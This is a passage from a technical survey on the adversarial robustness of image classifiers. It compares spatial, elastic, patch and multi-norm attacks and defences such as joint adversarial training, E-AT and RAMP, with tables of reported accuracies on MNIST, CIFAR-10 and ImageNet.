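All four norms compare two pictures position by position, so they can be large even when an object has barely moved. Suppose a handwritten "1" is a white upright bar, 20 pixels high and 2 wide, on a black background. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, which a person would hardly notice, 20 pixels along its left edge go from 1 to 0 and 20 just past its right edge go from 0 to 1. The change is 40 in L0, 40 in L1, 6.3 in L2 and 1 in L∞. For comparison, the usual L∞ limit on MNIST is 0.3, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 change of only 1.76 to give a digit a random wrong label.

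Even a proof of robustness at the usual perturbation budgets therefore doesn't cover shifting the image by one pixel. We need experiments to find out whether models that are robust to small pixel changes are also robust to shifts and other distortions.

### Rotations and translations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three numbers describe each change: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. With so few, the researchers could test every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts. A model passed on a picture only if it classified all 775 versions correctly.

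| Network | Clean | Random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

L∞ adversarial training made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it cut accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8% to 34.1%. Engstrom and colleagues describe the two kinds of robustness as largely "orthogonal", which fits the CIFAR-10 results but understates the harm on MNIST. When they combined L∞ changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

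Measured robustness also depended on the search method. A 200-step gradient attack left the two MNIST networks with 79.8% and 81.2% accuracy, so they looked equally robust, but the grid search left them with 26.0% and 1.2%. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient attack left 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random changes left 20.1%. The gradient attack was weaker because the model's loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, so the attack gets stuck on a low peak.

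Training on the transformations themselves worked much better. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised full-grid accuracy to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 52.8% on ImageNet.

### Thirty-two attacks of five types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a broader comparison. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one type of attack at one maximum size, and then tested every network against 32 attacks. These were L∞ and L2 attacks at six sizes each, L1 attacks at seven, and two types that no norm on pixels describes:

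- The elastic attack, at seven sizes, moves each pixel a short distance and smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels travel together. The picture looks as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it.
- The JPEG attack, at six sizes, converts the picture into the frequency patterns that JPEG files store. It limits the change to each of those values instead of the change to each pixel.

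Each attack targeted a random wrong class. The researchers used 50 steps in testing and 10 in training. The elastic attack was harder to optimize, so they used 100 steps in testing and 30 in training, but they weren't confident that even 100 steps fully optimized it.

Training against the other attacks protected against weak elastic distortions, but training against elastic distortions transferred poorly to the other attacks. When the elastic training limit was 4 or more, accuracy generally rose against strong elastic attacks and fell against every other type. L2 training transferred somewhat better than L∞ training. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

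The same team put numbers on these patterns in a follow-up with a similar set-up, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They scored each model against each attack by adding up its accuracy at six attack sizes and dividing by the best accuracy that training against that same attack had achieved:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model at size }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on this attack at size }\varepsilon_k}.$$

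A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained for the attack. As the elastic training limit rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the score against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 81 to 91, while the score against L∞ attacks fell from 37 to 36 to 31. An ordinary network scored only 7 against L∞ attacks, so elastic training gave some protection against them, though less at higher limits.

The next table gives results for L∞ and L2 training. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that the models never met in training: L1, elastic, JPEG and three new ones that simulate fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. (L2 budgets here are on the scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.)

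| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Average, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

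Moderate L∞ training tripled the average score against unseen attacks, so a good deal of robustness transferred. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average for unseen attacks by about 5. An evaluator who tested only L∞ attacks would therefore have preferred the 16/255 model, even though it was less robust on average to unseen attacks.

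The advantage of L2 training appears only when training is fairly strong. The L∞ model trained at 4/255 has 83.9% clean accuracy and scores 42.3, almost the same as a straight line between the first two L2 models gives at that clean accuracy. Beyond that point, stronger L2 training keeps improving the average for a while, but stronger L∞ training lowers it.

### How the range of sizes changes the answer

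Suppose (with invented numbers) that an L2-trained model keeps 80%, 75%, 30% and 5% accuracy against elastic attacks of four increasing sizes, while a model trained on elastic attacks keeps 84%, 82%, 77% and 70%. The L2-trained model's average accuracy is 93% of the other model's at the two smallest sizes, where transfer looks nearly complete, but only 24% at the two largest, where it looks poor. Over all four sizes, it is 61%.

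Kang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately leaving out the small L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large L∞ and L2 ones. The L1 attack then seemed stronger than L∞, L2 and JPEG, and training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic distortion. Both impressions disappeared when they put the missing sizes back. Testing only small elastic distortions also misleads. In their follow-up, an L2-trained model seemed to defend well against elastic attacks until the distortions became large.

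The researchers suggest choosing each attack's range of sizes by its effect. At the smallest size, a model trained against the attack should classify clean pictures about as accurately as an ordinary model does. At the largest, the attack should either sharply reduce the accuracy of a model trained against it or change pictures enough to confuse people. Even then, doubling the size of an L∞ attack may not strengthen it as much as doubling the size of an elastic one, so they drew only conclusions that didn't depend on how the sizes were spaced.

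### ImageNet-UA

The follow-up paper turned this approach into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, where "UA" stands for unforeseen attacks. Defenders may train on anything except the attacks in the test. A much revised version from 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, uses the full ImageNet dataset and has 19 attacks, eight of which form the core test. The elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor attacks remain, and the other four are:

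- wood, which overlays a pattern of rings like wood grain;
- glitch, which cuts the picture into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each one;
- kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons;
- pixel, which makes parts of the picture blocky.

Each attack uses PGD to adjust the distortion's settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The benchmark's score is average accuracy over the eight attacks at a medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could still recognize the objects at that strength.

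Average accuracy is useful to a defender who expects one of the eight attacks but doesn't know which. An attacker who can choose would pick the most effective one, so the last column below gives each model's lowest accuracy across the eight.

| Model | Clean | L∞ = 4/255 | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
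| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

ConvNeXt models are modern convolutional networks, ViT models are vision transformers, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large set of unlabeled images. Among the three ResNet-50s, training against either L2 or L∞ attacks helped, and L2 training again did better on average despite its lower L∞ score. The L2 model's biggest gain was against JPEG attacks, where it kept 39.7% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for the L∞ model.

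DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, has the highest average in the table. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no L∞ robustness, yet its average is nearly twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. The networks also differ in size and training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. They still show that L∞ robustness can't be used as a proxy for robustness to distortions in general.

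These accuracies are all upper bounds, and some may be loose because the attacks follow gradients, an approach that failed badly in Engstrom and colleagues' tests of rotations and shifts.

### Patches

A patch attack changes a small part of the picture as much as the attacker likes. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues made a printable sticker that caused classifiers to report a toaster when the sticker was placed beside another object. Others have put stickers on stop signs to fool sign classifiers, and worn patterned spectacle frames to fool face recognition.

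A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a standard ImageNet picture. If it changes each colour value by 0.5, the change measures 3,750 in L1, 43 in L2 and 0.5 in L∞. The usual ImageNet budgets in the previous section's comparison of defences were 40, 3.0 and 4/255. Only L0, which counts changed pixels, describes such an attack naturally, with a budget of 2,500. But an L0 attacker with that budget is much stronger, because it can change pixels anywhere in the picture.

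The direct evidence on transfer is discouraging. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) found that PGD adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, both had very limited effect against well-known physical attacks, including the spectacle frames and the stickers. Kang and colleagues object that such tests cover only attacks that hide part of the picture, on narrow datasets. Of their eight attacks, kaleidoscope is the closest to a patch, because it also covers regions with solid shapes. Against it on ImageNet, the L∞-trained ConvNeXt kept 2.5% accuracy, compared with 46.2% for DINOv2.

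### Ordinary corruption

Blur, sensor noise and bad weather degrade pictures without an attacker choosing the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues found that L∞-trained networks did slightly worse than ordinary ones on randomly rotated and shifted pictures.

Training on varied but non-adversarial pictures can also help against attacks. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training picture, raised a ResNet-50's average score on the first version of ImageNet-UA from 13.2 to 23.2, while clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training a larger network on about a billion extra pictures raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0. Adversarial training reached much higher scores but lowered clean accuracy, which the other two methods did not.

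*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more models in a common situation, where someone has only a few thousand images and starts from a network already trained on a large dataset. The researchers took 40 such networks and trained them further on each of six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite images. They used two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and three training schedules, which made 1,440 combinations of network, dataset, loss and schedule. All training used L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255.

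They then measured accuracy on five kinds of picture: clean, attacked in L∞, attacked in L2 (budget 2), attacked in L1 (budget 75), and corrupted at medium strength by noise, blur, snow, compression and similar damage. The accuracies for the five kinds of picture on six datasets add up to a score out of 30. The table shows that score divided by 30, which is the average accuracy, for the longest schedule, in which the researchers trained the whole network for 50 passes. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-22k is a larger version with about 22,000.

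| Network | Earlier training | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 66% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet-22k | Ordinary adversarial | 53% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet-1k | TRADES | 55% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet-1k, adversarial | TRADES | 55% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 50% |
| Swin-base (transformer) | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | TRADES | 60% |
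| ViT-base (transformer) | ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 31% |

For ConvNeXt, TRADES added 13 points, the larger dataset added 11, and the larger network added 16. Earlier adversarial training on ImageNet-1k added almost nothing with the full schedule, but it helped when computation was limited. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places after only five passes, and also when the researchers trained only the final layer. Both shortcuts gave much lower totals, at best 7.7 after five passes and 9.1 with only the final layer trained, compared with 19.8 for the full schedule.

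The distinction between convolutional networks and transformers is too coarse to predict transfer. The two transformers in the table differ by 29 points, far more than Swin differs from the best ConvNeXt. The guide's conclusion that convolutional networks often do best seems to conflict with the previous section, where L∞ robustness transferred to L2 better in a transformer than in a ResNet-50, but the comparison here involves newer convolutional networks.

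The score is also an imperfect measure of transfer, because two of its five parts are clean accuracy and accuracy against the attack used in training. Every network had adversarial training of some kind, so we can't tell from the study whether that training helped against ordinary corruption. Among these networks, accuracy on corrupted pictures followed clean accuracy more closely than accuracy under any norm-bounded attack did, which suggests that handling corruption depends heavily on being a good classifier in general.

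### When the true class changes

A model can also be too stable. Adding a horizontal stroke, two pixels thick and six long, to the top of the "1" from the start of this section turns it into a "7".

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the "1" by one pixel | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | still "1" |
| Add a stroke to the "1" | 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 1 | now "7" |

The stroke is no larger than the shift in any of these norms, and it is much smaller in three of them, so any budget that allows the shift also allows the stroke. For example, if a defender raised the L2 budget to 6.3 to cover the shift, a model that was perfectly robust at that budget would have to classify the new "7" as a "1".

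More generally, let $d_{\text{true}}$ be the smallest change that alters a picture's true class and $d_{\text{model}}$ the smallest that alters the model's label. If $d_{\text{model}}>d_{\text{true}}$, some picture between the two distances has a new true class but keeps the old label, which is called an invariance-based adversarial example. Adversarial training can create such errors because it trains the model to give the original label to everything within the perturbation budget, including any pictures whose true class has changed.

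*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) found that norm-robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter a picture's correct label but not the model's prediction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to models with proven robustness. The researchers made changes small enough for the proofs to cover, which guaranteed that the models would keep their original labels. People gave the altered pictures new labels, so the guaranteed predictions were wrong.

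This matters more at larger budgets. At an L∞ budget of 0.4 on MNIST, an attacker can draw the new stroke in grey and fade the upright bar to 0.6, and many people would probably read the result as a "7". A change of 8/255 to a colour photograph rarely alters what a person sees, so the problem should be much smaller there.

### Are small changes a realistic threat?

Gilmer, Adams and Goodfellow called most work on defences a study of "toy games". They argued in 2018 that few real attackers need a small-norm attack, because they seldom have to stay close to a given picture. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it. Someone uploading a forbidden picture can choose a different one, crop it or add a border, and can keep trying until something gets through. If a model already makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, an attacker may only need to find one that it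 gets wrong.

Some attackers do have a reason to prefer changes that people won't notice. Kaufmann and colleagues point to online advertisers, who have altered pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. These changes need to preserve the advert's appearance for it to be worth showing. However, advertisers are free to exceed an L∞ limit of 8/255.

Defenders of norm-bounded tests reply that small changes are a minimum requirement. If $B$ is the set of changes within a norm budget, $S$ is the set open to a real attacker, and $\rho$ is robust accuracy, then

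$$B\subseteq S\quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho_S\le\rho_B .$$

A real attacker can make any change the norm test allows, plus others, so a model that fails the test also fails against that attacker. The test is also easy to define and repeat. A computer can check whether a change has an L2 norm below 0.5, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues needed human participants to check whether their distortions preserved the objects.

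The reply holds only when the real attacker can make every change in $B$. Someone who uploads an image file can do this by altering each pixel slightly, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control the rest of the camera's picture. A model with no L∞ robustness might therefore still resist the sticker. ConvNeXt-V2-large has zero L∞ accuracy but keeps 39.1% accuracy against elastic distortion, compared with 23.8% for the L∞-trained ConvNeXt. Carlini and colleagues claim that a lack of norm robustness "almost certainly" implies a lack of realistic robustness. That claim is sound for attackers who control the file, but too strong for those who can only distort or cover part of the scene.

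## Can one model be made robust to several threat models?

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can train one model on several. The attacker then picks whichever attack works on each picture, so the useful measure is union accuracy, the share of pictures that the model gets right under every attack in the set. Union accuracy can't exceed the model's accuracy in the norm where it is weakest, and it can be lower. Suppose a model withstands L1 attacks on three of four pictures and L∞ attacks on three of the same four. Its union accuracy is 75% if both kinds of attack beat the same picture and 50% if they beat different ones.

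Tramèr and Boneh (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. If the ensemble averages logits, for example, an attacker can succeed by fooling one classifier with a large enough logit margin to outweigh the other.

### A task where no model resists both L1 and L∞

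Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data the conflict between norms is unavoidable. In their artificial task, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

If $p_0=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=3$, then η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time.

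An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can barely touch the strong feature but can shift every weak feature past zero to the other label's average. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum of the weak ones, which averages 300, by only 2. Two simple classifiers therefore fail in opposite ways:

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ = 0.06 | L1 = 2 |
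|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The theorem covers every classifier, including ones that use all the features. With these budgets, the error rate averaged over the two attackers is at least 50%, so no classifier does better than one that gives every input the same label.

The proof needs only one fixed attack of each kind. The L∞ attack moves every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label, and the L1 attack reverses the strong feature. After the L∞ attack, an input with label +1 has its strong feature distributed as it is for label +1 and its weak features distributed as they are for label −1. An input with label −1 has the same distribution after the L1 attack, so no classifier can tell the two apart.

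Let $p$ be the share of such inputs that the classifier labels +1, and let $q$ be the same share for the opposite mixture, where the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. The accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\text{acc}_\infty=\tfrac12(p+1-q),\qquad \text{acc}_1=\tfrac12(q+1-p),$$

which add up to 1. Better attacks within the same budgets can only lower them.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. When the strong feature can land in any of $N$ positions, the average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

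The theorem depends heavily on the budgets. With an L∞ budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the sum of the weak features would still have the right sign 97.7% of the time, and the same classifier would also resist the L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh also warn that their distribution is much simpler than real data and that their result needn't mean adversarial examples are inevitable. A person can recognize a dog in a photograph after someone repaints four pixels or slightly alters every pixel, so photographs evidently contain enough information to resist both attacks. The theorem doesn't settle whether current training methods can find that information.

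### What joint training costs

Tramèr and Boneh then tried two ways of training on several attacks. "Max" runs every attack on each picture and trains on the one that causes the highest loss. "Avg" trains on all of them and averages the losses. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2, they measured:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
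| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Joint training is far more robust to the union of attacks than training on any single norm. But a model that matched each specialist in that specialist's norm, and failed on the same images under every norm, would reach 71.8%, almost 20 points more than Max did.

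Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, as in the L∞-trained network. At an L2 budget of 2, this network kept 78.4% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack but 14.0% under the boundary attack, which uses only the labels the model returns. The network's first layer had learned filters that output zero until a pixel passes a threshold of about 0.3. Most of an MNIST picture is black background, so these filters start out inactive and their gradient is zero. An L2 attacker could activate them by raising a few pixels above 0.3, but the zero gradient doesn't indicate that direction. An L∞ attacker limited to 0.3 can't activate them on black pixels anyway, so the masking doesn't affect the attack used in training.

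This is probably also why the Carlini and Wagner attack overestimated the L2 robustness of an L∞-trained MNIST network in tests by Brendel's and Pintor's teams. The jointly trained networks learned similar thresholds. Training against PGD can therefore teach a model to obstruct gradient attacks in one norm while making it truly robust in another.

The trade-off on CIFAR-10 was milder. The budgets were 4/255 in L∞, which is half the usual one, and 7.8 in L1:

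| Training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Max came within about five points of the 66.2% that a model with no trade-off could reach. Both jointly trained models also had 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so they met both demands there and the conflict appeared only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the models had memorized more because they couldn't learn features robust to both attacks.

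### One attack that uses all three norms

Max and Avg run a separate attack for each norm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged them into one, called multi steepest descent or MSD. At every step, it works out the best next move for each norm, pulls each result back inside that norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

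$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big)\ \text{ for } p\in\{1,2,\infty\},\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}\ \mathcal L\big(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)},\,y\big).$$

Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in norm $p$, and $P_p$ moves the change to the nearest point within that norm's budget. In the two-pixel model from the earlier sections, suppose the permitted steps are 0.05 in L∞, 0.1 in L2 and 0.12 in L1. The L∞ step (0.05, 0.05) cuts the margin by 0.35, the L2 step (0.06, 0.08) by 0.50 and the L1 step (0, 0.12) by 0.48. MSD takes the L2 step, then compares all three again from the new point. The change always stays within at least one budget, but the attack can reach it through a sequence of steps that no single-norm attack would take.

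On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, Maini and colleagues reported:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% robust accuracy against the union of threat models, compared with 42.1% for Max and 34.9% for Avg. Its lead is smaller over the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh themselves reported for Max at the same budgets, though the two teams tested with different attacks. MSD was also easier to tune. It exceeded 50% with about 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, whereas Max exceeded 40% with only a tenth of them.

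The CIFAR-10 figures probably overstate MSD's robustness. When Scionis and colleagues retested a model that Maini's team had trained on all three norms, it scored 36.0% in L∞, 58.9% in L2 and 40.3% in L1. If this is the model in the table, its union accuracy is at most 36%, not 47%. The retest used a slightly larger L∞ budget, 0.031 instead of 0.030, but that can't explain a drop of 12 points.

### Quick fine-tuning

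Joint training takes a lot of computation because each norm adds an attack. In their 2021 paper on fine-tuning, Croce and Hein proposed leaving out L2. They reasoned that a linear model robust in both L1 and L∞ must also be fairly robust in L2, and that neural networks seem to behave similarly. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), switches between L1 and L∞ attacks and runs only one at a time. It also starts from a network already robust in one norm, so it needs only a few passes through the data.

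They compared E-AT with the other methods by fine-tuning the same L∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for three passes. SAT, an earlier method, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. The figures are averages over five runs at the usual budgets:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
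| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

(The time in the first row is for the original L∞ training.)

Three passes of E-AT took eight minutes and raised union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. Max took 23 minutes to reach the same score. All five methods scored within two points of one another, and the gaps between Max, MSD and E-AT are within the variation between runs, so the choice among those three depends mostly on training time. MSD did not show the large advantage it had in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

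E-AT's L2 result supports the argument for leaving L2 out. The fine-tuned network scored 68.1% in L2 even though fine-tuning used no L2 attacks, almost the same as the 68.7% that Croce and Hein got from a ResNet-18 trained only on L2. The gaps were larger in the other norms. A network trained only on L1 scored 59.5% in L1, 11 points more than the fine-tuned network, and one trained only on L∞ scored 48.1% in L∞, 4 points more.

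The method also works on much larger networks. Three passes of E-AT on a very large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network by Gowal's team brought union accuracy to just over 51%. A single pass produced the first ImageNet model robust in several norms.

### RAMP

Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo some of a model's existing robustness. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network lost much of its L∞ robustness after one epoch of fine-tuning with either L1 attacks or E-AT. They focused on L1 and L∞ because, at the usual budgets, these two attacks have the largest search spaces and produce the most different images.

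Their method, RAMP, attacks each picture in both norms and compares the predictions. If the model still gets the L∞-attacked version right, a penalty pushes its prediction on the L1-attacked version towards the same probabilities. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\max}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{r_{ij}} .$$

$\mathcal L_{\max}$ is the larger of the losses on the two attacked versions, as in Max. The second term covers only the $n_c$ pictures that the model still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack. For picture $i$, the model gives class $j$ probability $p_{ij}$ under the L∞ attack and $r_{ij}$ under the L1 attack. With two classes, if the right class gets 0.6 under the L∞ attack and 0.2 under the L1 attack, the penalty is 0.38. If the L1 probability rises to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.02.

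RAMP can also combine adversarial training with ordinary training to protect accuracy on clean pictures. It trains two copies of the model from the same starting point, one on clean pictures and one on attacked ones. It then compares the two updates layer by layer and adds the useful part of the clean update to the adversarial one.

After one pass of fine-tuning, RAMP kept 14% more union robustness than E-AT and 28% more than training on L1 alone, measured on the training images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.2% clean accuracy. Fine-tuned networks reached union accuracy of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result improves on E-AT's record by about two points but probably takes more computation, because RAMP needs two attacks per image and E-AT needs one.

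Better training in a single norm can matter as much as adding norms. In the retest by Scionis and colleagues, the ResNet-18 that Rade's team trained only on L2 attacks beat Maini's three-norm model at the usual budgets, by 3 points in L1, 18 in L2 and 8 in L∞. Maini's model was ahead only in L0, which neither team trained on, with a DOI of 64.6 compared with 50.1. Rade's training recipe is newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norms, but choosing between these models by their training norms alone would have favored the one that was weaker in L1, L2 and L∞.

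### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

The union covers an attacker who picks one kind of change for each image, but not one who combines part of one budget with part of another, such as half the L∞ budget with half the permitted rotation and shift.

Against a linear model, an attacker gains nothing by mixing perturbations from different norms. If the full L∞ attack lowers the margin by 0.6 and the full L1 attack lowers it by 0.8, half of each lowers it by 0.7, less than the L1 attack alone. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a broad class of linear models in their artificial task, combining rotations with L∞ changes makes a strictly stronger attack than either alone.

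Neural networks behaved much as the linear analysis predicts. The table gives the accuracy of models trained with Max on both kinds of change:

| Dataset | Kinds of change | One kind per picture | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |

The MNIST model looks robust to both L∞ changes and rotations, but its accuracy falls another 21 points when an attacker combines a little of each. Robustness to threat models tested separately is therefore weak evidence of robustness to their combinations, at least when some of them aren't defined by norms.

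### Attacks that the defender hasn't seen

Some methods try to make a model robust to attacks that nobody specified in advance. Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw and colleagues, measures a perturbation by how much it changes a neural network's internal activations, rather than by a pixel norm. This distance is meant to track what people notice, so that training against perturbations that are small by this measure also protects against many distortions that no pixel norm describes.

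Dai and colleagues' variation regularization adds a penalty to ordinary training against a norm-bounded attack. For each image, it searches for two versions permitted by the threat model whose internal features differ as much as possible, and it penalizes that difference. If the features vary little within the threat model used in training, they may also vary little just outside it.

Training on several norms may help here too. Jiang and Singh tested RAMP on unseen attacks taken from Laidlaw's work, and it kept 26.1% accuracy against all of them together, so an attacker free to choose among them would succeed on about three pictures in four. On pictures with ordinary damage such as noise and blur, it averaged 75.5%. They describe both results as better than earlier methods'.

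A defender can also wait for a new attack to appear and then fine-tune the model against it. This looks practical given the E-AT results, where a few minutes of training added robustness to another norm to a small network. The main difficulty is the forgetting that Jiang and Singh observed, because an attacker can always go back to an older attack. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed reducing this forgetting by penalizing how far attacks move the model's logits.

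### Refusing to answer

Stutz and colleagues instead used confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches the model to be less confident on attacked pictures. At test time, the model rejects any input on which its confidence is below a threshold. The low confidence is meant to extend to attacks that make larger changes or use other norms, even though training used only one kind of attack.

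A confidence threshold can increase the change an attacker needs to fool the two-pixel model. On the clean picture, the right class leads by 1 in logits, which gives it a probability of 73%. If the model rejects any prediction with a probability below 70%, it still accepts the clean picture, but an attacker must make the wrong class lead by 0.85 in logits. The smallest successful change grows from 0.20 to 0.37.

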